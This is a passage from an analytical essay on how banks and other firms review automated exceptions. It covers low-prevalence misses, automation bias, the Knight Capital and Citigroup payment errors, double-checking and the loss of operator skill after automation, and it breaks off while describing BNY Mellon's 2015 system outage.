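Feedback makes the effect stronger. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies that told people after every trial whether they had been right, perhaps because this kept reminding them how rare the targets were. In some tests with road hazards and cancer cells, the effect appeared only with feedback. A sanctions analyst seldom learns that a released payment should have been blocked, so the effect may be weaker in this kind of work than in the laboratory.

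In some sorting tasks without feedback, the opposite happens, and people widen the category to include milder cases as clear ones become rare. An analyst who drifted this way would report more harmless customers instead of missing more criminals.

The low-prevalence effect does not always need feedback. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) gave no feedback to 60 people who searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether people had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering explained most of the low-prevalence effect. The study relied on people's own reports and did not control whose minds wandered, so it is weaker evidence about causes than its title suggests.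 The explanation still seems plausible for someone who reads similar alerts all day.

A rule can raise the overall share of faults in a queue and still leave one kind of fault extremely rare. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) found that detection by players of a baggage-screening game fell steeply as an item became rarer. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the game's 78 illegal items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted those only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. So even if a quarter of a bank's alerts are genuine, its analysts may do badly at spotting a type of fraud they see once a year.

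Most attempts to stop people from missing rare targets have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improved detection, but they also increased false alarms. Later experiments have had mixed results on whether a second searcher helps, which matters to banks that require two people to approve a decision.

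When Becker and colleagues scattered 50 known targets with feedback among 250 ordinary trials, people found more of the real targets and still raised few false alarms. But when people had to look for both a T and an O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the known targets included it. Seeded tests, which are known faulty items that a bank deliberately puts into the stream, might therefore help reviewers notice mainly faults that resemble the tests.

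### Complacency and automation bias

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews related research. Complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little, occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Experts and beginners are both prone to it, and simple practice does not eliminate it.

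Automation bias means following a system's output instead of weighing the evidence. It can lead people to overlook a problem because the system did not point it out (an omission error) or to follow wrong advice (a commission error). Reviewers who see only exceptions will miss any problem in an unflagged item. They can also make omission errors within a flagged item, as with the changed account number in the Cuba Street payment. A reviewer who blocks a sound payment because the software flagged it makes a commission error.

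Automation bias can lead a reviewer to agree with a flag, while long experience of false alarms can lead them to dismiss it. In the gauge experiment, 56% of the alarms from the false-alarm-prone aid were genuine, and students accepted about a third of the false ones. Where only one alert in several hundred is genuine, the habit of dismissing alerts is probably stronger than automation bias. If the software also shows a preliminary verdict such as "low risk" beside the alert, automation bias favours dismissal too.

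### How far the laboratory resembles a bank

The experiments apply to some queues much better than others. Faults are common in a repair clerk's queue, so the low-prevalence effect should matter little there. Most compliance alerts turn out to be harmless, so reviewing them is closer to the conditions in the experiments.

Even so, reviewing an alert is unlike searching for a letter. The students looked for something in plain view and answered within seconds. Some misses with simple pictures may come from a habit of pressing the "absent" key. An analyst may spend several minutes on an alert, can ask a colleague and usually has to write down a reason, which gives time to reconsider. But the evidence an analyst needs may not be on the screen. Analysts also do this work for years, and the faults they look for may be far rarer than the 2% to 5% typical of the experiments.

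Results from real workplaces suggest that the problem is serious but do not show what causes it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Difficult images, fatigue and poor equipment could all contribute. To calculate comparable figures for money laundering, someone would have to know how many of the customers whom analysts cleared were laundering money.

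### What a bank's false-alarm rate measures

People in the industry often say that more than nine in ten money-laundering alerts are false alarms. Such figures usually count every alert closed without a report as false, including genuine cases that reviewers dismissed by mistake. If 80 out of 300 alerts are genuine and reviewers wrongly dismiss 24 of them, the bank will record only 19% of alerts as genuine instead of 27%. Managers may conclude that the rule is too sensitive and change it to flag fewer cases. Reviewers who hear that nearly all alerts are false may also investigate the next one less carefully.

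Half of the transactions in U.S. Bank's below-threshold tests led to a suspicious activity report, which is a reason to be careful with such generalisations. But this was only one bank, and a suspicious activity report does not prove a crime.

A bank with more alerts than its staff can handle may let a backlog build up, give each alert less time, or suppress some of them, as U.S. Bank did. A backlog of money-laundering alerts is dangerous because the payments have usually gone through already and the customer can keep making more. The bank holds a payment that triggers a sanctions alert, but the waiting customer may press the bank to release it.

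Analysts who have less time per alert probably write less detailed explanations. If an analyst closes an alert with the note "known customer", a second reviewer can't tell whether the analyst checked the other party. Reviewers can also reason poorly without a backlog. Staff at Deutsche Bank Trust relied on a lawyer's assurance when they released the fuel oil payment.

### When filtering improves detection

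Defenders of exception queues can reply that reviewing everything would be worse. The invented bank's 300 or so reviewers have five minutes for each flagged payment. If they read all one million payments, they would have nine seconds for each, and only one in 10,000 would be faulty, compared with one in 333 in the queue. The research on rare targets suggests that they would then miss an even larger share of the faulty payments.

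This is right if the filter catches enough of them. Let r be the rule's recall, h the share of flagged faults that reviewers catch, and a the share of all faults that the same staff would catch by reading everything. Filtering finds more faults if

r × h > a

Suppose staff who read everything would catch 40% of faults. If a rule flags 90% of faults (its recall) and reviewers catch 70% of those, filtering finds 63%, which is much better. But recall differs between kinds of fault. If the rule flags only half of the cases of some new fraud, filtering finds 35% of them, and if it flags none, filtering finds none, so reading everything would be better for that fraud.

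The bank also has to give reviewers the time it saves. If it cuts staff until each alert gets one minute, h may fall, and some of the advantage would disappear.

Good flags may also improve reviewers' speed more than their accuracy. In the gauge experiment, the perfect aid halved the time that students took to report a failure, but their d′ was not significantly higher than without an aid. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid were slower and less accurate than students with no aid. The unaided students had only one gauge to watch, while a bank has a million payments, so these results do not show that a bank should switch off its filter. But a filter can save work without improving the judgments left to reviewers.

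### Messages that nobody treated as alerts

Reviewers also have to recognize that a flag calls for action. On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a software error that lasted about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had failed to install new code on one of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market. That server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which no longer counted how many shares Knight had already traded for a customer. While handling 212 customer orders, the server sent millions of orders to the market, resulting in 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

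Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market opening at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of Knight's staff. The emails referred to the order system and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them to diagnose the problem afterwards.

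The SEC calls the emails a potential opportunity to find and fix the error, but it is hard to say whether they would have been enough. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003, so a reader who didn't know the code was still on a server might have found the word "disabled" reassuring. A useful alert would have gone to a particular person with an instruction, such as to check all eight servers before trading began.

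When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in one of the firm's accounts. But their monitoring tool raised no automatic alerts and did not display the account's $2 million limit, so they had to know it. The account collected positions from several sources, which made it hard to tell where these had come from. During heavy trading, the tool's reports were also late and inaccurate. Staff could see that something was wrong, but nobody was reading the emails that contained the clue to the cause.

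Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, according to the SEC (2013). In its earlier reviews, Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and checked that they worked as intended, and had given too little attention to how the order system itself might fail.

### Managing air traffic by exception

At Knight, staff who saw the positions had little time to find out what was wrong. Dekker and Woods examined this kind of problem in air traffic control in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999). Aviation planners had proposed letting aircraft choose their own routes and keep their own distance from each other, with controllers stepping in only for exceptions.

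No such system existed, so the researchers invented incidents for it. In the one they describe most fully, four experienced controllers, an airline pilot and a flight dispatcher looked at a picture of a future radar screen. They had studied the new rules beforehand, partly from mocked-up handbook pages. In the scenario, two streams of traffic were crossing when one aircraft lost its radio and stopped reporting its altitude, just after its crew had announced a climb. The group had to decide what to do and marked its ideas on the picture.

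The controllers could not agree on how high the silent aircraft was or where it would go. One wanted to take command of all incoming traffic at once, but others said this would cause a "mad scramble". Asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre would have swamped the controllers with messages. Taking command of only the nearest aircraft might have steered them into others that were still choosing their own course. Someone suggested a general warning, but nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do, so there was little to warn pilots about. In the end one controller asked, "do we have to do anything?"

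The air traffic controllers had to decide when to intervene. If they acted early, they had to restrict many aircraft on little evidence, because they didn't yet know which ones would be affected. If they waited, they knew more but had to give detailed instructions to a few aircraft while the situation was already getting worse. Dekker and Woods argue that an automatic alarm does not solve this dilemma, because someone still has to choose its threshold. If the threshold is low, the alarm sounds before anyone can tell whether there is a problem, and if it is high, the controller takes over in the middle of an emergency.

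They also doubt that controllers would learn from experience when to act. After a close call, controllers may start to act earlier. But when they act early and nothing happens, they can't tell whether they prevented an accident or interfered for no reason, so they may gradually go back to waiting.

This is thin evidence. Six people discussed still pictures without a time limit, under rules that were new to them, and no comparison group handled the same incident with ordinary control. Dekker and Woods report similar conflicts in their other invented incidents, such as thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure. They argue that training could not remove the dilemma, but they did not test this. They do cite a 1976 report on real steel plants, where supervisors of newly automated equipment often let faults grow because they didn't know whether stepping in would interfere with the machine's own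 corrections.

The dilemma is milder for a single payment, because a bank can hold the payment while an analyst investigates, whereas a controller can't stop an aircraft in mid-air. When many transactions go wrong together, the dilemma is closer to the controllers'. If unmatched trades start piling up at 6 p.m., a manager can either stop a system that may be working properly or wait for better evidence and have less time to act before the 9 p.m. deadline.

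Dekker and Woods recommend that the machine continuously show how hard it is working to keep things on target, so that people can look into a problem before it crosses a threshold. This is sensible, but somebody then has to watch the system while nothing is flagged, which exception queues are meant to make unnecessary.

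## Errors made while people repair exceptions

A reviewer who judges an exception correctly can still make an error while repairing it. The item has left the automated process that programmers built and tested, so someone has to finish it by hand, perhaps by retyping a payment into another screen, changing an account number after a phone call or telling the software to skip a step. People make mistakes in all of these tasks, so an exception queue adds some errors while it removes others. At the US bank Citigroup, repairing exceptions worth $280 in total led to a credit of $81 trillion.

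### Citigroup's $81 trillion credit

In mid-March 2024, a sanctions screen at Citigroup stopped four payments to a customer's escrow account in Brazil, according to *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in 'near miss'* (Gandel and Franklin, 2025), which the Financial Times published after seeing an internal account of the incident. The bank quickly cleared the payments, so the alerts were apparently false alarms. But the payments stayed stuck in the system, and staff could not complete them in the normal way.

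The bank's technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand in a rarely used backup screen. The amount field already contained 15 zeros, which the user had to delete, but the employee left them in. A second official, who had to check the entry before the bank processed it at the start of the next business day, also missed the mistake. In April the bank credited the account with $81 trillion. Gandel and Franklin do not explain how the zeros produced this figure, since $280 with 15 more zeros would be $280 quadrillion.

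A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and caught the entry 90 minutes after it posted. The bank reversed it several hours later. No money left Citigroup, and the bank reported the incident to the Federal Reserve and the OCC.

Citigroup replied that its "detective controls promptly identified the inputting error between two Citi ledger accounts". Detective controls find errors after they happen. *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025) quotes a fuller version of the statement, in which the bank added that nobody could have executed a payment of this size and that its preventive controls, which block errors before they happen, would have kept the money in the bank. *Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes* (Estrada, 2025) reports that the bank confirmed to Fortune that someone had made a manual error but did not confirm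 the amount.

The bank's reply is plausible, but these controls may have worked only because the error was so large. If the employee had turned $280 into $28,000, the balances would have looked less strange, and the payment would have been small enough to leave the bank.

In the same month, an employee in Citigroup's wealth-management business pasted an account number into the field for the dollar amount and almost moved about $6 billion to a customer's account. Staff found the mistake on the next business day (Gillespie, 2025, *Citi's wealth unit reports $6B near miss*). An internal report that the Financial Times saw lists 10 near misses of $1 billion or more at Citigroup in 2024 and 13 in 2023, counting cases in which the bank processed a wrong amount but could recover the money. Former regulators and risk managers told the newspaper that near misses of this size were unusual. However,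 nobody can compare banks properly because banks do not have to report near misses. Calculating an error rate from the 10 cases would also require the number of manual entries.

Gillespie reports that Citigroup has since fully automated the process behind the $81 trillion entry and set up a companywide tool to vet large, unusual payments. The tool is also a routing rule, and it would probably let a mistaken $28,000 payment through.

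### The Revlon payment

Citibank made its best-known manual error when its software had not flagged anything. Staff were working by hand because the software had no standard way to do what they needed.

Citibank was the administrative agent for a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, so it received Revlon's payments and passed them on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020 it meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest but sent about $900 million, enough to pay off the loan. The trial judge, Jesse Furman, described in detail how this happened, and the appeals court kept the substance of his findings in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022).

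Some lenders were leaving the loan in exchange for a share in other Revlon debt, so Citibank had to settle their part and keep the loan running for everyone else. The easiest, and perhaps only, way to do this in Flexcube, the bank's loan software, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. Flexcube would then pay every lender the interest due. To keep the principal from going out as well, staff had to send it to a "wash account", an internal bank account.

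This required them to select three fields, FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL, and enter the wash account's number in each. The bank's manual listed all three. The employee who entered the transaction set only PRINCIPAL, and Flexcube sent the money to the lenders.

Citibank required three people to handle such a transaction. An employee of the contractor Wipro in India entered it, a second Wipro employee checked it, and a Citibank manager in Delaware approved it. All three believed that setting the PRINCIPAL field was enough to send the principal to the wash account. The manager saw that field filled in and replied that the principal was going there. Before the last step, Flexcube displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank and a prompt to confirm, but no amount. The interest was supposed to leave the bank, so the same warning would presumably have appeared if staff had filled in every field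 correctly.

The next day, staff saw that the principal had gone out and at first blamed a fault in Flexcube. The lenders had less reason to suspect a mistake, because the sums matched, to the cent, what Revlon owed them. Some returned the money, but ten asset managers kept about $500 million. Furman ruled in their favour in 2021. The appeals court ruled for Citibank on 8 September 2022 (East & Partners, *Citi Wins Errant Revlon Wire Transfer Appeal*, 2022).

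The backup screen and Flexcube had a similar design flaw. Each produced the harmful result unless the user prevented it, by deleting 15 zeros on the backup screen or filling in two more fields in Flexcube. Staff learn such quirks when they use a screen every day, but if they use it rarely, they have to remember them or look them up. Citibank's manual contained the right instructions, but staff who are sure they know a procedure have no reason to consult it.

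### Checking someone else's work

Suppose each of three people misses one error in ten. If they work independently, only one error in a thousand will get past all three. That figure is too low if they share a mistaken belief, as at Citibank, because an error that gets past one of them will probably get past the others. It is also too low if people check less carefully because they know that somebody has already looked.

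*Lean back or lean in?* (2023) describes an experiment on this second problem. Forty-two students in Berlin searched pictures of circuit boards for defects. They had to move a small window across each blurred picture to see it clearly, which let the researchers record how much they inspected. Some worked alone, while others believed they were double-checking a robot that had marked the defects it found. The robot marked every defect in the first three-quarters of the task and then missed five.

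Students who followed the robot found an average of 3.3 of these five defects, while those who worked alone found 4.2. Yet both groups uncovered almost all of each board and rated their own effort as high. The researchers suggest that the students who followed the robot still searched the boards but paid less attention to what they saw. If that is right, a bank can't judge the quality of a check by how long the checker spends on an entry.

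People also check less carefully when someone else shares the checking. In an earlier experiment by Cymek and Manzey (2022), pairs checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first person made almost no errors, the second checked less and less often and missed more of the remaining faults than people who worked alone. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* reports that people who shared the job of watching an automated system found 25% fewer of its failures than people who did the job alone, so the team as a whole did no better than one person. The effect disappeared when participants expected feedback on their individual performance. A bank could likewise tell its checkers which errors they had let through, but only those that somebody later finds.

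Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) studied second checks in hospitals for *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*. They observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses of medicine to 1,523 children. The nurses nearly always made the required second check, but the second nurse usually knew the first one's answer. Errors were no less frequent or severe with such checks than when one nurse checked alone, and a double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes. Only about 1% of the checks were fully independent, according to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of this research, so the study provides little evidence about how well independent checks work.

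*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, found that nurses took the shortcut partly because the wards lacked the staff and time for independent checks. The hospital required two signatures, and nurses could get them with a quick look together. Some nurses also thought a full check of a familiar medicine was pointless. One said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". A bank official who approves similar entries all day could easily reason the same way.

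A bank can make the second check more independent by having another person type the payment from the original instruction, without seeing the first version, and having software compare the two, much as two firms match their trades. This would catch most typing errors, but it might not have caught either of Citigroup's. A second person using the same backup screen could have left the zeros in, and a second person with the same belief about Flexcube would also have set only one field. To catch these errors, somebody would have had to compare the outgoing amount with the amount the customer or borrower had asked the bank to pay.

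### Deadlines

Time is especially short before the 9 p.m. deadline for affirming trades. If ten clerks have 60 unmatched trades at 7:30 p.m., they can spend 15 minutes on each. On a day with twice as many trades and the same share of mismatches, they have seven and a half minutes for each mismatch, and the clerks whose help they need at the other firm are just as busy.

DTCC reported a higher cancellation rate for April 2025, a month of record volumes. This weakly suggests that pressure causes errors, since hurried mistakes may account for some of the difference.

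### How often people make mistakes

Few financial firms publish error rates together with the number of transactions behind them. *Human factors in financial trading* (Leaver and Reader, 2016) reports such a rate for an energy-trading firm that books about 37,500 transactions a year. Over two years, staff submitted about 750 usable incident reports, which the paper puts at 1.08% of transactions. The firm's controls caught and corrected the error in 70% of the incidents. The remaining 30% amount to about three per thousand transactions.

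Slips and lapses of memory played a part in 61% of the incidents. The researchers classed 185 incidents, about a quarter of the total, as "fat fingers", or typing errors such as an extra digit in a price. When a slip was the only problem, colleagues or controls usually caught it. The errors that got through were more likely to combine poor teamwork with a failure to notice or understand what was going on. In one incident, someone validated a purchase when the trading desk had wanted to bet on a falling price. *Near misses in financial trading* (2018), a follow-up, describes teamwork and awareness of what is going on as a "last line" of defence against errors.

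The true rate is probably higher than 1.08%, because staff reported incidents voluntarily and could report only those they knew about. They may also have been more willing to admit a typing error than a bad decision. The rate covers all of the firm's trades, so it does not show how often people make errors when repairing exceptions.

Better figures exist for retyping, though they come from medicine. In *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023) pooled results from papers published between 1978 and 2008. They counted errors per field, which in a payment would be an item such as the amount or the account number. The last column of the table shows what each rate would mean for a ten-field form if errors in different fields are independent.

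| Method | Wrong fields | Forms with at least one wrong field |
|---|---|---|
| One person types the data | 0.29% | 2.9% |
| Two people type the data independently and a third settles differences | 0.14% | 1.4% |
| A person reads medical records and picks out the data | 6.57% | 49% |

People who had to find and interpret information made over 20 times as many errors per field as people who only typed it. Repair clerks do both kinds of work. Copying a stuck payment into another screen is mostly typing, while working out which of a customer's three accounts a vague instruction refers to is closer to interpreting information.

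Typing everything twice only halved the error rate. If two typists each got 0.29% of fields wrong independently, they would both get the same field wrong less than once in 100,000 fields. Some of the difference between the expected and reported results may arise because the rates come from studies that used different forms and ways of counting. The person who settles differences can also choose the wrong version, and two typists may misread the same bad handwriting in the same way.

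### What repair errors add to the cost of a false alarm

The invented bank that processes a million payments a day flags 30,000 of them, and nearly all are sound. Suppose 1% of those, about 300, get stuck after an analyst releases them, as the payments to Brazil did, and a clerk has to retype them. If each has ten fields and clerks type as accurately as the people in the medical studies, about nine payments a day will end up with a wrong field. That is almost as many errors as the ten faults a day that the rule misses. Many of the nine would do little harm, because a payment with an invalid account number bounces.

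The threshold for flagging a payment should take these errors into account. It was t = R / L, where R is the cost of a review and L the loss from a miss. If q is the chance that flagging a sound payment leads to a new error, and D is the average cost of such an error, the threshold becomes approximately

t = (R + q × D) / L

In the example, q is about 0.03%. With R at $5 and both L and D at $10,000, each false alarm costs about $7.90 instead of $5, so the bank should review only payments with at least a 1 in 1,270 chance of being faulty, instead of 1 in 2,000. Finding out why released payments get stuck would be better still, since that would lower q without letting more faults through.

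### Manual and automatic affirmation

In securities settlement, software seems to be more reliable than people. DTCC reports that in 2025, firms that affirmed trades by hand met the 9 p.m. deadline for about 89% of them. The average was 99.55% in DTCC's main automatic workflow and 96.41% in a second one, which compares the investment manager's allocations with confirmations that the broker has sent separately.

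Like the overall affirmation rate, these percentages measure punctuality and do not show how many trades were wrong.

The automatic group also consists of trades that have already passed a test, since DTCC's software affirms a trade automatically only after the matching service finds that the records agree. A trade whose records still differ at 9 p.m. cannot be among the automatic successes. If two clerks resolve a mismatch at 6 p.m., the software can then affirm the trade, which presumably counts as automatic even though people did the difficult part.

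The clients differ as well. DTCC attributes the lower rates partly to the many custodians and investment managers outside the United States that don't use automatic affirmation. The 9 p.m. deadline in New York is usually 2 a.m. in London, so a London firm without a night shift will miss it for some trades however careful its clerks are. The manual rate also rose by about five percentage points from 2024 to 2025, perhaps because firms were still adapting to next-day settlement in 2024.

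Sorting cases by difficulty can distort a comparison between people and software. In an invented example, a firm gives 9,000 simple trades to software and 1,000 difficult ones to people.

| | Simple trades | Difficult trades |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate if software handles them | 0.2% | 10% |
| Error rate if people handle them | 0.1% | 4% |

The firm records 18 errors in 9,000 automatic trades, or 0.2%, and 40 errors in 1,000 manual trades, or 4%. In this example, people are better than software at both kinds of trade, but their error rate is twenty times higher because they handle the difficult ones. If the software handled the difficult trades too, the firm would have 118 errors instead of 58.

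A fair comparison requires people and software to process the same items. *Text data extraction for a prospective, research-focused data mart* reports a small comparison of this kind, using the results of 100 lung-function tests. The software's results were fully reproducible, while manual double entry led to six errors in 1,100 data points, or 0.5%. Five of these were typing errors, including two wrong patient record numbers. People are therefore probably worse than software at copying structured data. But the comparison used only structured text, which software reads best, whereas items in a repair queue are often there because software could not process them.

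### What happens as software takes over more items

If N is the number of items, s the share that go straight through, a the error rate among those, and m the error rate among items that people handle, then

total errors = N × (s × a + (1 − s) × m)

When a firm raises s, people handle fewer items, but m is likely to rise because software usually takes over the easiest of the remaining work. In the next example, a firm with 10,000 items automates 1,000 moderately difficult ones. The software gets 0.5% of these wrong, compared with 1% when people handled them. Nothing else changes.

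| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-through rate | 80% | 90% |
| Errors in automatic items | 16 of 8,000 (0.20%) | 21 of 9,000 (0.23%) |
| Errors in manual items | 50 of 2,000 (2.5%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Total errors | 66 | 61 |

The total falls even though both error rates rise, and neither the people nor the software has become worse at anything. The total depends on whether people or the software do better on the 1,000 items that moved, and on whether people handle the rest as well as before. They may not, because they now get less practice and use some screens less often. If their error rate on the remaining items rises from 4% to 4.5%, the whole gain is lost.

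Counting errors also leaves out how much they cost. Manual screens often let staff do things the normal route does not, such as overriding where a payment goes, so a firm might make fewer errors but more expensive ones. The Revlon payment and Citigroup's near misses fit this pattern, but they are weak evidence for it because newspapers and courts seldom deal with small errors.

No published figures settle what happens in practice. To find out, a firm would have to record how many items its staff repaired, how difficult those items were and how many were still wrong afterwards, before and after it automated more of the work. A manager who sees only that the manual error rate has risen from 2.5% to 4% might conclude that the clerks have become careless and automate the last 1,000 items too. If the software gets 10% of those wrong, it will make 100 errors where the clerks made 40.

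## How operators' skill changes when routine cases disappear

Clerks who repair only exceptions get less practice with ordinary transactions, which could also raise their error rate. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the best-known argument that automation can leave operators less able to step in when it fails. The paper is mainly about industrial plants that run continuous processes, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. It draws on earlier studies and reports no new experiment.

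### Bainbridge's argument

Engineers who design an automated plant may regard the human operator as unreliable and try to automate as much as possible. But they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify, so the operator has to do the rest. The designers did not choose these remaining tasks to suit people's strengths, and they may have given little thought to what help the operator needs with them.

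Operators still have to take control when the automation fails. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. This skill fades without use, so an operator who has watched a screen for years may perform like a beginner. The operator also has trouble interpreting the instruments, because an odd reading could come from the original fault or from a clumsy correction.

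Taking over also requires knowledge of how the plant behaves. People recall best what they use often, and Bainbridge argues that they develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. They will probably not understand or remember much of what they learn in a classroom without practical exercises. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing when they take over. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

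Automation usually hands over control when something is already wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual and has more to do. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

Only part of Bainbridge's argument applies to a bank. A payments clerk doesn't steer anything, and a payment can often wait while someone looks up a procedure. Exception clerks are also busy all day, unlike an operator who watches an automated plant. Bainbridge accepts that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience, but an exception clerk gets that experience almost entirely from unusual transactions.

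### What a settlement department can lose

Staff may forget how to complete a transaction without the software, including which screen to use, what to enter first and whom to call at the other firm. Instructions help only if staff consult them, which they did not do before the Revlon payment.

Staff may also lose their sense of what is normal. A clerk who handles all of a customer's payments learns that the customer pays its Vietnamese supplier early in the month, always in dollars and never more than $100,000. Probably nobody writes this down. A clerk who sees only exceptions may know a lot about rejected payments but have little idea whether a particular one is unusual for that customer.

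Clerks used to learn on simple transactions before moving on to difficult ones, but those who join after automation start with the exceptions. Bainbridge reports a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. If so, a bank might see no decline in skill for years after it automates, because its experienced clerks are still there.

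### An accounting firm that gave up its software

The closest field evidence in finance comes from an accounting firm in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) found the case by chance while interviewing the firm's staff about automation in general, and they describe it in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*.

The firm kept records of its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, machines and cars. Accountants spread the cost of these assets over several years, a practice called depreciation, and the amount deducted in a company's accounts can differ from the amount in its tax return. For example, a client might buy a machine for €100,000 and, in the first year, deduct €10,000 in its accounts but €25,000 in its tax return. The accountant has to record the €15,000 difference and track it in later years. Otherwise, the differences build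 up and become hard to trace.

In 2008 the firm bought a specialised program for this work. Accountants entered the price of each asset and chose a depreciation method, and the program calculated the figures and produced finished tax reports. Its vendor updated it whenever the law changed. The reports were so reliable that the accountants largely stopped checking them, even though they were still legally responsible for the content. When the tax office asked questions, one accountant copied the answers the program suggested.

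As a precaution, managers had made one accountant responsible for attending outside courses and teaching the others, but one of them recalled often tuning out during this training because the program already took care of everything. The program could also explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely used the explanations.

In 2015 the firm replaced the program and its main accounting system with one standard system, which had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to do that work in Excel. The colleague who had attended the courses left soon afterwards. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking why figures in the balance sheets did not match. Nobody had recorded the depreciation differences, and one accountant said that they "didn't even know" the old program had been doing this. The firm had to bring in consultants from the old program's vendor to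 trace the differences and correct the reports.

These accountants did not know the step existed, so they could not look it up as someone who had only forgotten how to do it could. The case involves both forgetting and a failure to learn. Two of the accountants had joined around the time the program arrived and had never learned the finer points of the work. A colleague with 15 years at the firm had once known these finer points but was now unsure how to do the task.

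To recover the skill, the accountants studied old client records in an offline version of the program and tried to work out its logic from the spreadsheets it exported. They read its manual and the tax rules, and asked colleagues in other departments. The firm held workshops where the accountants solved example cases, sent them on Chamber of Commerce courses and had them write manuals. This time attendance was compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the firm dropped the program, their skills were clearly improving. The firm then tried again to automate some repetitive steps.

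The study is based on 25 interviews with 16 people between 2016 and 2020. Only four of them had lost skill, and the researchers relied on their memories instead of testing what they could do. The length of the automated period is also uncertain. The later paper gives seven years, while *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) gives more than a decade for the same firm. The accountants also got a new system and more work at about the time their best-trained colleague left, so lost skill can't account for all of their difficulties. But it is the most plausible explanation for why they didn't record the differences, since some of them didn't know they had to.

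Other studies of whether business software reduces skill have mixed results. The 2018 paper cites one that found no loss among users of a company-wide planning system, and another that found people knew less about the task but more about the software. That knowledge may be a good substitute as long as the firm keeps the software.

According to Rinta-Kahila (2024), the firm's accounting manager still thought the automation was highly beneficial and believed the team was unprepared because it had become complacent. The manager may well be right about the benefit, since the program had produced correct reports for years and saved a lot of work.

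These accountants entered every asset and sent off every report rather than working from an exception queue. They still lost the skill, because the program did the reasoning between those two steps. A bank that wants its clerks to stay in practice therefore has to let them work through ordinary transactions themselves, not just show them the results.

### Measured performance in cockpits and clinics

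For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as tracking their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments.

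These results support Bainbridge's concern about knowledge more than the concern about manual control. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying also did worse on the thinking tasks. But the researchers did not test the pilots before they began flying automated aircraft, so the study does not show whether the pilots had lost skill, or how much.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared doctors' performance before and after four Polish clinics introduced AI that points out possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. They looked only at examinations done without AI and counted how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the clinics introduced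 AI and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Lost skill is only one possible cause. The two groups consisted of different patients, and the workload rose from 795 examinations in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it in the earlier period. A change in patients or working conditions could explain this, but so could weaker skills. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to forget how to search, so they may instead have searched less carefully because they had become used to getting help.

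That distinction would matter to a bank. If clerks have become less attentive, they may recover once they know the software is off. If they have forgotten the work, or never learned it, they may need months of training, like the accountants.

### When BNY Mellon and Mizuho had to work without their systems

System failures show whether staff can still take over, but several things usually go wrong at once. In August 2015 the US custodian BNY Mellon lost the software that calculated the net asset values of its clients' funds. This figure is the value of a fund's holdings minus its debts, and funds use it to set their daily price per share. The bank's copy of the software became corrupted on 22 August while the supplier, SunGard, was changing an operating system. The backup became corrupted too, so the bank could not switch to it, according to FinTech Futures' *BNY Mellon ‘back to normal’ today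 after SunGard system outage*.

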